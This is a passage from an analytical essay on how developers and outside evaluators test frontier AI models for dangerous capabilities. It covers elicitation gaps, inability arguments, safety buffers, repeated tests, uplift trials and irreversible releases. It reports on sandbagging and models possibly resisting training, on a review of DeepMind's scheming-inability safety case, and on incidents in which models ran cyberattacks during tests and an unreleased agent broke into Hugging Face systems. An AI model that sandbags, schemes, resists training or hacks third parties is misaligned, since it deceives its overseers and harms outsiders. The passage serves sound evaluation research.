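The main check on sandbagging is to train the model further on correct solutions, which should make it difficult for the model to keep performing badly. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could evade this only after a sudden, large jump in ability, which developers might notice by tracking how performance changes from one model to the next. But Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Cases* that a sufficiently advanced system might eventually resist the training itself. An ability hidden by sandbagging, like any ability that no human can draw out,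 matters mainly if the system acts on its own.

### Old models in published research

Academic studies pose an additional problem for someone who wants to know what AI cannot do, because the model they test is often well behind the best one available. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records published from 2022 to early 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150.

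In the median paper, the best model tested lagged the best one available at the time of testing by 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag grew by about four points a year. Even in 2026, 185 of 3,868 papers tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, a model from the early days of ChatGPT.

The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers do not say when they ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days between testing and publication. Other assumptions gave medians from 3.8 to 14.8 points, and the median for the 746 papers with a usable date was 3.52 points. Papers that state a date may also be more careful in other ways, so the true median for the whole literature could well be higher.

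Readers usually cannot tell how hard the researchers tried to elicit the model's abilities. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether it was on. Among papers on models that could use tools, only 5.6% of the full texts disclosed whether the model had access to any. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

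Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether researchers who report failures had tested weaker models and found no sign of it. They did not rerun any of the studies, so their audit cannot show how many negative findings would change with a current model. To illustrate how weak settings might compound, they take a coding benchmark score from 80.8% down to 9.9% through nine successive downgrades. Six of the nine effects are estimates, and several steps also switch to an older model, so the drop does not measure the elicitation gap.

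### The inability argument

A developer that declares a capability absent relies, explicitly or not, on the argument that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if nothing restrained it. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. Their version has six parts, which come down to three premises.

1. The tests cover the threat, so a model that fails them could not help cause the harm.
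2. The testers drew out as much ability as real attackers could.
3. Later improvements will not close the distance between the model's performance and the dangerous level.

Goemans and colleagues worked out what such an argument would require for hacking, including its "defeaters," or ways it could fail.

**Covering the threat.** In an example from Goemans and colleagues, a technically competent person with no security expertise uses a model to attack critical infrastructure. Testers choose hacking puzzles that require similar skills. They also need to know how novices and apprentice security workers would do on the puzzles with only an internet search, because otherwise they cannot tell what score would show that the model provides real help. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest routes to harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.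 This is plausible but not certain, since models can fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at ones people find hard.

The premise fails if the developer overlooks a route. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, and nobody can list attacks that haven't been invented yet, so the template relies on monitoring after release to catch such attacks. Developers also have a commercial incentive to choose tasks their models do badly on. Having outside experts review the tasks would help with both problems.

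**Matching attackers' effort.** How hard testers must try depends on which attackers they are worried about. Simple prompting might be enough to show what a careless amateur could do. To show what a well-funded group could do, Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers refine prompts, tools and training until further work brings little improvement, keep up with techniques that others publish, and let independent reviewers read the transcripts.

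Wallace and colleagues described their assumed attacker in unusual detail, as someone with machine-learning expertise, specialized data and computing time worth millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy a score of 75% on the same point. The policy tied elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers but did not specify those resources.

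A test can miss a capability even when the testers have a large budget. A government might own a private collection of software vulnerabilities that would make better training material than anything the evaluators have. Training can also fail because the examples are too few or too similar, or because they demonstrate a method that does not suit the model when another would.

Clymer and colleagues considered failure after training on human demonstrations the best evidence of inability. They gave less weight to failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successes and so can do little if the model never succeeds. By that standard, OpenAI's evidence about gpt-oss is somewhat weaker than it looks, because it came mainly from reinforcement learning. But Clymer and colleagues were writing before developers used reinforcement learning to train their leading reasoning models, and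 when Wallace and colleagues briefly tried training on demonstrations for hacking, it helped very little. It is unclear which kind of failure should now count as stronger evidence of inability.

To allow for later improvements, a developer can show that the model is far below the dangerous level, or watch for new techniques and test again when they appear. The second approach works only if the developer can still withdraw the model. It also fails if a new technique arrives suddenly, or if the model learns from its users to do something it could not do at release.

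All three premises have to hold, so modest doubts add up. If a developer is 95% sure of each one and the doubts are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 86%, which leaves a 14% chance that a capable model would pass unnoticed. In the earlier example, with a 10% prior and a loss ratio of 1,000, a pass would lower the odds that the capability is present to about 0.016, still 16 times the permitted level. This assumes that the tests never miss the capability when the premises are true, and the odds would be higher if they sometimes did.

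### Safety buffers

A safety buffer is a margin between the test score that triggers action and the score believed to be dangerous. If a developer believes that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 70% of a set of tasks, it might apply safeguards at 50%. A developer can also build the margin into the scoring. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and counted a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

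To estimate how large the buffer should be, a developer needs to know how much the model might improve before it can test again or withdraw the model. Compute-equivalent gains offer one way to do this. Let *G* be the total gain that the developer expects over that period. If scores rise steadily with each tenfold increase in training compute, then

*buffer in points = points gained per tenfold increase × log₁₀ G*

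At 15 points per tenfold increase, the buffer should be about 12 points for a *G* of 6 and about 20 points for a *G* of 20.

*G* is hard to estimate. Two techniques that each give a gain of five might give 25 together, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish and had too little data to check. They suggest tracking how the gain from the best available techniques grows over time. A developer could also retest its older models with current tools and record how far their scores rise. The increase may be larger than most developers would accept as a buffer. Better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer-overflow test by 66 points, from 5% to 71%.

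The formula also assumes that ability grows smoothly. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin more directly by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails a simplified cyberattack even with hints is further from danger than a model that fails only at the last step of a realistic attack. Where scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, as in the Security Institute's hacking exercises, the buffer should at least cover the improvement an attacker could expect from a larger budget.

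A larger buffer produces more false positives, but Davidson and colleagues note that developers can manage with a smaller one if they monitor how customers use and modify the model.

#### What Anthropic admitted in 2024

Anthropic's first safety policy included a buffer of this kind, meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and published several shortcomings, which remain in the update log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Some evaluations had "lacked some basic elicitation techniques," such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company said it could not confidently predict such buffers with its techniques. It had used observations and rough predictions instead.

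Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal. It said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that standard techniques might have produced "slightly better model performance." A member of the company's stress-testing team, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, wrote more bluntly that "there was significant under-elicitation," but that the models were too far from the thresholds for this to matter.

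That defense is reasonable and probably correct for the models of 2024. But it depends on knowing how far the models were from the threshold, and in one area Anthropic had no test designed to establish the required margin. Davidson and colleagues had estimated that one of the missing techniques, step-by-step reasoning, was alone equivalent to more than nine times the training compute. Even half that gain would have used up most of a sixfold buffer.

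As models improve, developers can also rely less on a model being far below the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### The comparison with medical mimics

Some of the conditions that doctors rule out before a brain death examination have rough equivalents in AI testing.

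| What can hide brain function | How doctors exclude it | Similar problem for a model | How evaluators can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedatives | Measure the drug or wait at least five half-lives | Refusals | Train the model to comply and count the refusals that remain |
| Drugs that paralyze the muscles | Stimulate a nerve and look for a twitch | Faulty or unfamiliar tools | Set an easy task that needs the same tools |
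| Cold | Warm the patient to at least 36°C | Too small a token budget | Raise the budget until the score stops rising |

The nerve test is especially worth copying because it checks the patient being examined, whereas a positive control shows only that the test works on some other model. An easy task with the same tools is a similar check on the model being tested.

The medical list has advantages that evaluators cannot copy. Most of its items specify a number, while nobody knows how many prompts are enough to test a model. Doctors also do not have to worry about sandbagging, because an unconscious patient cannot deliberately do worse on a test. Finally, doctors look for a catastrophic injury on a scan, which gives them a positive reason to expect that brain function has ceased. Evaluators have at most a general reason to expect inability, such as a model's small size or its failure at much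 simpler tasks, and that reason is disappearing for the most capable models.

Above all, evaluators have no complete list of the ways a test can miss a capability. Goemans and colleagues divide them into inadequate effort and sandbagging, but say that the completeness of this division is "left as an assumption." Inadequate effort includes failing to use elicitation techniques that nobody has invented yet, which evaluators cannot rule out. Doctors cannot prove that their list of conditions that mimic brain death is complete either, and they have learned of some from individual cases. But human bodies stay much the same, so a list that has worked for decades will probably work next year, while a list of elicitation techniques can go out of date within months.

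Evaluators could still rule out other explanations, as doctors do, before they count a missing response as evidence that a capability is absent. They often record a refusal or an interrupted run as a failure. In the power electronics study, 10 of one model's 11 failed runs ended when it reached the token limit. Under the medical rule, evaluators would set those 10 aside until they had rerun the model with a larger token budget, and would count only the remaining failure as evidence of what it could not do.

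## Repeat tests, second examiners and waiting periods

A second test is useful only if it can succeed where the first one failed. In Hocker and colleagues' mannequin experiment, about 56% of the trainees did not notice that the simulated patient was breathing. If two of them had worked independently, both would have missed it about 32% of the time. But if the breaths were too faint for anyone to see, a second trainee would not have helped.

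### How clear results combine

The developer in the worked example has a 10% prior, a loss ratio of 1,000, and a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity. One clear result leaves the odds of the capability at 0.012, but the rule permits at most 0.001. The developer could add more tests of the same quality and declare the capability absent only if every test is clear.

| Clear results in a row | Odds if the tests' errors are independent | Odds if 5% of capable models evade every test | Chance that a harmless model sets off at least one false alarm |
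|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.0014 | 0.0072 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.00015 | 0.0076 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.00002 | 0.0085 | 34% |

If the errors are independent, each clear result divides the odds that the model has the capability by nine, and three clear results are enough to declare it absent. False positives become more common, because a single detection now blocks the declaration. Among 1,000 such models, going from one test to three cuts the false negatives from ten to 0.1 and raises the false positives from 90 to 244. If a false positive costs one unit and a false negative costs 1,000, the total cost falls from 10,090 to 344.

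A fourth test lowers the total slightly, to 320, but a fifth raises it to 370. After four clear results, a detection on the fifth test would still leave the odds that the capability is present at only 0.00015, so the developer should declare it absent anyway. A rule that let the fifth test block the declaration would mostly restrict harmless models.

The third column of the table shows the odds if 5% of capable models evade every test, perhaps because all the tests leave out the same tool. Each test still catches 90% of capable models overall. The odds stop falling near 0.007, about seven times the permitted level. They rise slightly after the second test, because a model that evades the tests always passes, while a harmless model sometimes sets off a false alarm. Even with no false alarms, the odds could never fall below 0.0056. Repeating these tests could be enough only if fewer than 1%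 of capable models evaded them all.

A different kind of test can overcome this limit. Suppose that after two clear results the developer runs a new test that catches 90% of capable models, including 90% of those that evade the earlier tests. If the new test is also clear, the odds drop to 0.0008, which is low enough. A third clear result from the original kind of test would have left them at 0.0076.

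A developer choosing a confirming test should look for one that fails for different reasons than the first. If the first test relied on prompts, the second could involve further training of the model. Doctors diagnosing brain death face the same choice. An undetected sedative that misleads the first examiner will also mislead the second, but it will not mislead a scan for blood flow.

### Screening before a deeper evaluation

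A developer can also start with cheap tests and run a deeper evaluation only on the models that do well. This saves money but has the opposite effect on errors, because a negative result at either stage is enough to declare the capability absent. With two independent tests of the quality above, false alarms fall from 10% to 1% while misses rise from 10% to 19%. At a loss ratio of 1,000, this procedure is worse than a single test.

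Screening is safe only if the first test misses almost no dangerous models, because nobody re-examines a model that it clears. In the worked example, the test would need a sensitivity of more than 99%. Developers can get close to this by setting a low threshold, so that even a mediocre score triggers the deeper evaluation.

An easy test stops being useful once every new model passes it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but that these results did not make a strong case for high risk either. Judging the risk from leading models therefore depends on slower and more expensive studies.

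### Outside evaluators and their access

An outside team may bring methods that the developer lacks, but only if the developer lets the team use them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

- With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, and they receive little information about the model.
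- With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and they receive substantial information.
- With white-box access, they can examine all of the model's internals and train it further, and they receive comprehensive information.

Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives. This fits the arithmetic above, because an evaluator who can only send prompts may run into the same refusals as the developer's own testers, while one who can retrain the model has a way around them. Deeper access can also reduce false positives, because evaluators can repeat tests and understand the results better. However, it might leak secrets, and developers must spend staff time supervising it.

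Outside evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own, but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and on background knowledge of earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Such an evaluation can catch faulty reasoning, but if Anthropic had failed to draw out the model's full ability on those benchmarks, METR's conclusion could have been wrong for the same reason.

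Another weakness of late testing, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends that embedded assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

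OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the arrangement fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

An outside reviewer with deeper access has already partly disagreed with a developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold by then.

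Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning and have to trust METR on much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that there were redactions.

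### Reviewing the argument instead of repeating the tests

A second team can also check the reasoning from the tests to the conclusion without repeating the tests. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how employees used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, a small example of mistaking missing evidence for evidence of absence. METR also criticized the survey's sample size and framing.

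METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. The declaration was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown this when it published the report.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a more extensive review. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument ran roughly as follows:

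1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as good at hiding its actions as the most skilled humans, and to understand its own situation well enough.
2. In tests on substitute tasks, the model did not show both abilities at the required level.
3. Therefore the model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months on the review, with six people each working roughly one day a week for three months. Their main objection was to the first premise. Google DeepMind supported it with the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. The reviewers found little evidence for this claim beyond a short paragraph, and they offered counterexamples in which people caused severe harm without hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update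 from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' minimum for "severe harm." Google DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set their own minimum, which was $1 billion for financial losses. Both cases were accidents, so they do not show how often ordinary oversight would stop deliberate sabotage, but they do show that one harmful change can get past oversight without any unusual skill at concealment.

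Repeating Google DeepMind's tests would not have exposed this problem, because the problem lies in the assumption about which abilities matter. Outside review is therefore a good example of a check that fails for different reasons than the tests do. But this review was limited, because Barrett and colleagues had little contact with the company, did not receive a description of the complete system, and could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy the model.

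Reviewers may also depend on the company they are reviewing. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if developers can veto reviews, readers cannot tell how many critical reviews were blocked.

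### Uplift trials

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. It can reveal problems that tests of the model alone would miss, such as users not understanding its advice. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether people contribute anything to the result.

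Most behavioral researchers worry mainly about claiming an effect that does not exist, but in a safety trial, overlooking a real effect is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend that each trial have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold improvement in performance. They also advise against relying on strict corrections for multiple tests. This advice is consistent with the earlier use of the Bonferroni correction, where the evaluator presumed danger and the correction made it harder to declare a capability absent. Most uplift trials presume that AI has no effect, so the same correction makes danger harder to detect.

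If a trial finds no significant difference, the researchers should run an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every effect larger than a limit chosen in advance. Without this test, a model could appear safe only because the trial had too few participants.

#### The wet-lab trial

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" of biological risk, and that the results remained ambiguous. It did not name the trial, but it probably meant the 153-person trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported that month in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They thank four Anthropic employees for help with the study, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it. CSIS contrasted this same trial with the study of written protocols.

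The participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. In the summer of 2025 they had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

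Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The single task that came closest to showing a clear benefit was growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

These results are weak evidence that AI gives no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its null result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.67 and should lower the odds that AI has an effect that large by only a third.

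Other measures suggest that AI did help somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was larger in the AI group. An unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Whether the trial supports a declaration of absence depends on how large an effect would be dangerous. The upper end of the 95% range for the main measure was a 2.62-fold increase, so the trial would count as evidence of safety in an equivalence test with a fivefold limit, but not in one with a twofold limit.

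The trial also had an elicitation gap. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A trained user might have gotten much more from the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

Tests on a computer may err in the other direction and exaggerate the danger, because they leave out the manual skill that laboratory work requires. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. One study of each kind is more informative than two of the same kind, because the two kinds have different weaknesses.

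### What waiting does in each field

Waiting helps doctors diagnose brain death because sedatives clear, a cold body warms up, and any recovery has time to become apparent. An AI model that nobody is training does not change, so no hidden ability will surface just because a month has passed. Delay helps only if people use the time to learn more about the model.

Evaluators can use a waiting period to improve elicitation. Charnock and colleagues note that longer access lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faults and run the tests again. Evidence from ordinary use may also accumulate, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 between February and May. This evidence has the same weakness as any null result, since people might not have tried to use a capability or might have succeeded without telling anyone.

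The main problem with waiting is that developers keep releasing new models. Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both came out while the wet-lab trial was running, and participants received Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. When Hong and colleagues published their results six months later, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gives this as a main reason such studies leave the risk ambiguous. A doctor who waits 24 hours can examine the same patient again, whereas a year-long study gives a developer an answer about a model that many users have already stopped using.

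Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crossed a set limit. This would be much faster, but it is a form of screening, so the most serious errors would be failures to flag dangerous models. The relationship between scores and uplift might also not hold for models more capable than any in the earlier trials, and there are still very few trials from which to estimate it.

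Waiting is also safe only if precautions stay in place. Doctors who delay a brain death examination keep the ventilator running. A developer that releases a model without safeguards while a trial is under way is treating the dangerous capability as absent before it has the evidence.

### How often to test again

Every declaration of absence needs an expiry date or a trigger for new tests because models keep changing. Anthropic originally set a three-month interval between evaluations. Its last evaluations before October 2024 finished three days late, and the company said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, according to its policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026).

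Better elicitation reduces the chance of missing a capability that a model already has, but a longer interval between tests gives a newer model more time to acquire one unnoticed. Anthropic's latest releases came ten weeks apart, and at that pace six months would be long enough for two new generations.

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, requires reports both on a schedule and after certain events. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its publicly available models and some internal ones. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. If Anthropic judges that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that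 judgment.

Triggers suit the problem better than a fixed interval, since danger depends on what a model can do rather than on the date. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model is "significantly" more capable. If its quick tests underestimate a model, they could fail to trigger the analysis that would have revealed the mistake.

Outside review is less frequent. The policy requires it only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report is too heavily redacted for the public to judge its conclusions. If Anthropic wrongly placed a model below the threshold, the policy might not require outside review when a second opinion would be most useful. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases, and Anthropic sometimes goes beyond the minimum, as it did with METR's reviews.

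Google DeepMind relies on a safety margin between tests. According to Barrett and colleagues, if a model stays below an alert level, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing will not reach the dangerous level. The reviewers point out that developers are trying to improve some of these abilities, because a model that understands its situation is also a better product. They recommend that a safety case state which observations would invalidate it.

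### When testing does harm

A test can itself cause damage, as critics of the apnea test warn, so more testing is not always safer. AI evaluations carry risks too, as an incident during an OpenAI evaluation showed in July 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Partly because of such incidents, the company later raised its estimate of the risk from smaller hazards, such as AI models tampering with an organization's systems, from "very low" to "low."

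Other evaluators have begun to check their own work. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan found no evidence that AI agents had hacked third parties during its evaluations.

Evaluators should consider the harm a test might do when deciding whether to run it. In the worked example, a fourth test is not worth running if its expected cost, including any damage, exceeds about 4% of the cost of a false positive. Doctors limit the danger of the apnea test by leaving it until last, so a patient who still has a reflex never undergoes it. Evaluators could likewise run their riskiest tests only if safer ones have not settled the decision.

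## Decisions that cannot be undone

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Wrongly declaring a dangerous capability absent can therefore do far more damage when users hold their own copies, even if the model and the test results are identical.

A decision is irreversible to the extent that people cannot get back the options they had before it, or can do so only with great difficulty or expense. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every decision is irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody can recover the time. The difficulty and expense of restoring what was lost determine whether a decision is irreversible in the sense that matters.

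Irreversibility is different from severity. Sunstein notes that the loss of a wisdom tooth is permanent but is no reason for special precautions. By contrast, declaring a living patient dead is among the worst mistakes a physician can make, but a colleague who sees the patient breathe can still correct it while the ventilator is running.

### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered the choice between preserving a redwood forest and logging it. Authorities who preserve the forest can still log it later, but they cannot bring it back once it is logged. Arrow and Fisher concluded that when the authorities are unsure of the costs and benefits, it is worth giving something up to wait for better information. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) applied similar reasoning to a highway around Paris that threatened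 public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

The benefit that such planners overlook is option value. The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a two-period version of the theory. For a developer that waits one period before deciding whether to release a model,

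*option value = E[max(release, withhold)] − max(E[release], E[withhold])*

where E means the expected value. The first term is what the developer can expect if it learns the truth and then chooses. The second is the best it can expect if it has to choose without learning anything. The difference is never negative, because a developer that learns the truth can always make the choice it would have made anyway.

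Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Releasing the model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If the capability is present, a permanent release does 400 of harm, while a release withdrawn after one period does 100. Whatever the developer chooses, it learns at the end of the first period whether the capability is present.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
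|---|---|---|
| Release permanently now | 10 + 10 − (5% × 400) | 0 |
| Wait, then release if the capability is absent | 95% × 10 | 9.5 |
| Release now, and withdraw if the capability is present | 10 − (5% × 100) + (95% × 10) | 14.5 |

A developer that compared only "release permanently now" with "never release" would be indifferent, because both are worth zero, but waiting is better than either. If the developer learned nothing by waiting, a permanent release in the second period would bring 10 and risk the remaining 300 of harm, for an expected value of −5. The developer would then never release the model, so the whole 9.5 is option value. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision is valuable only if the decision-maker will learn something, and that the information is valuable only if the decision is still open.

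A release that the developer can withdraw is worth 5 more than waiting, because it brings the first period's benefit of 10 with an expected harm of 5. But this depends on monitoring to find the capability once people are using the model. If monitoring had only a 50% chance of revealing it, and the harm otherwise continued, the release would be worth 7.25 in total, and waiting would be better provided that further testing could still establish whether the model has the capability. In this example, monitoring would need about a two-in-three chance of success for early release to be better.

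*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but that it can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### Organ recovery and withdrawal of support

A declaration of brain death can be retracted, but the actions that follow it usually cannot be undone. Once surgeons remove the heart, no later finding can help the patient. Stopping the ventilator is slightly less final, because staff have a few minutes to restart it.

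Continuing support lets doctors change course later, but this is useful only while they can still learn something, as when sedatives are clearing or a recovery might still appear. Once the patient has met every criterion, more waiting is likely to reveal much less, and meanwhile the patient's heart may stop or the organs may deteriorate. Being able to change course is therefore a good reason for the waiting periods before a declaration, but a weaker reason for a long delay afterwards.

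Sunstein describes another sense of irreversibility that fits these cases better. People who call a species' extinction irreversible often mean that nothing else could replace the species, not just that restoring it would be expensive. This does not make the species infinitely valuable, and people still accept trade-offs. Killing a donor whom doctors wrongly declared dead is irreversible in the same sense, because saving other patients with the donor's organs does not make up for it.

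### What a developer can take back

AI releases vary much more in how far the developer can undo them.

| Situation | What the developer can take back | What monitoring can still correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | Nothing that people have already downloaded | Mainly decisions about later models |
| **Hosted access** | Future use, but not answers that users have saved | Abusive accounts and weak safeguards |
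| **Limited release** | Partners' access, if the model stays on the developer's computers | Problems that partners find before a wider release |
| **Internal use** | The model's permissions, or the model itself | Misuse or misbehavior that staff notice in time |
| **Stolen weights** | Nothing | Security flaws, before another theft |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that a developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but a release can never be undone. The developer also cannot see how people use their copies. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. If a skilled team removes the safeguards and shares the altered model, people who could not have removed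 them themselves can download it.

Hosted access is much easier to stop. In June 2026 a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. The government lifted the directive on June 30, after government researchers had tested the safeguards. So a developer can withdraw a hosted model and later restore it, but withdrawal does not erase what users have learned or disable other models trained on the model's answers.

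A developer may also be reluctant to withdraw a hosted model. In a ruling that Sunstein discusses, the American judge Stephen Breyer reasoned that officials are less likely to abandon a nearly completed project than one they have just started. A developer could feel similar pressure to keep a model running if thousands of businesses depended on it. In that case, the developer should not count on withdrawing it as promptly as the example assumes.

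A limited release gives selected partners access first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a restricted preview of a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The purpose of such a release is often to let defenders fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the chance that a typical defender will succeed:

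*μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protections in place, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps. If defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, the same head start succeeds 70% of the time. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

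A model can do damage outside the company that built it even if it is never released. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey reports that OpenAI's investigation traced the intrusion mainly to IM1, a research model that OpenAI had never released and was running with reduced safeguards during hacking evaluations. OpenAI could not undo the intrusion by shutting down IM1.

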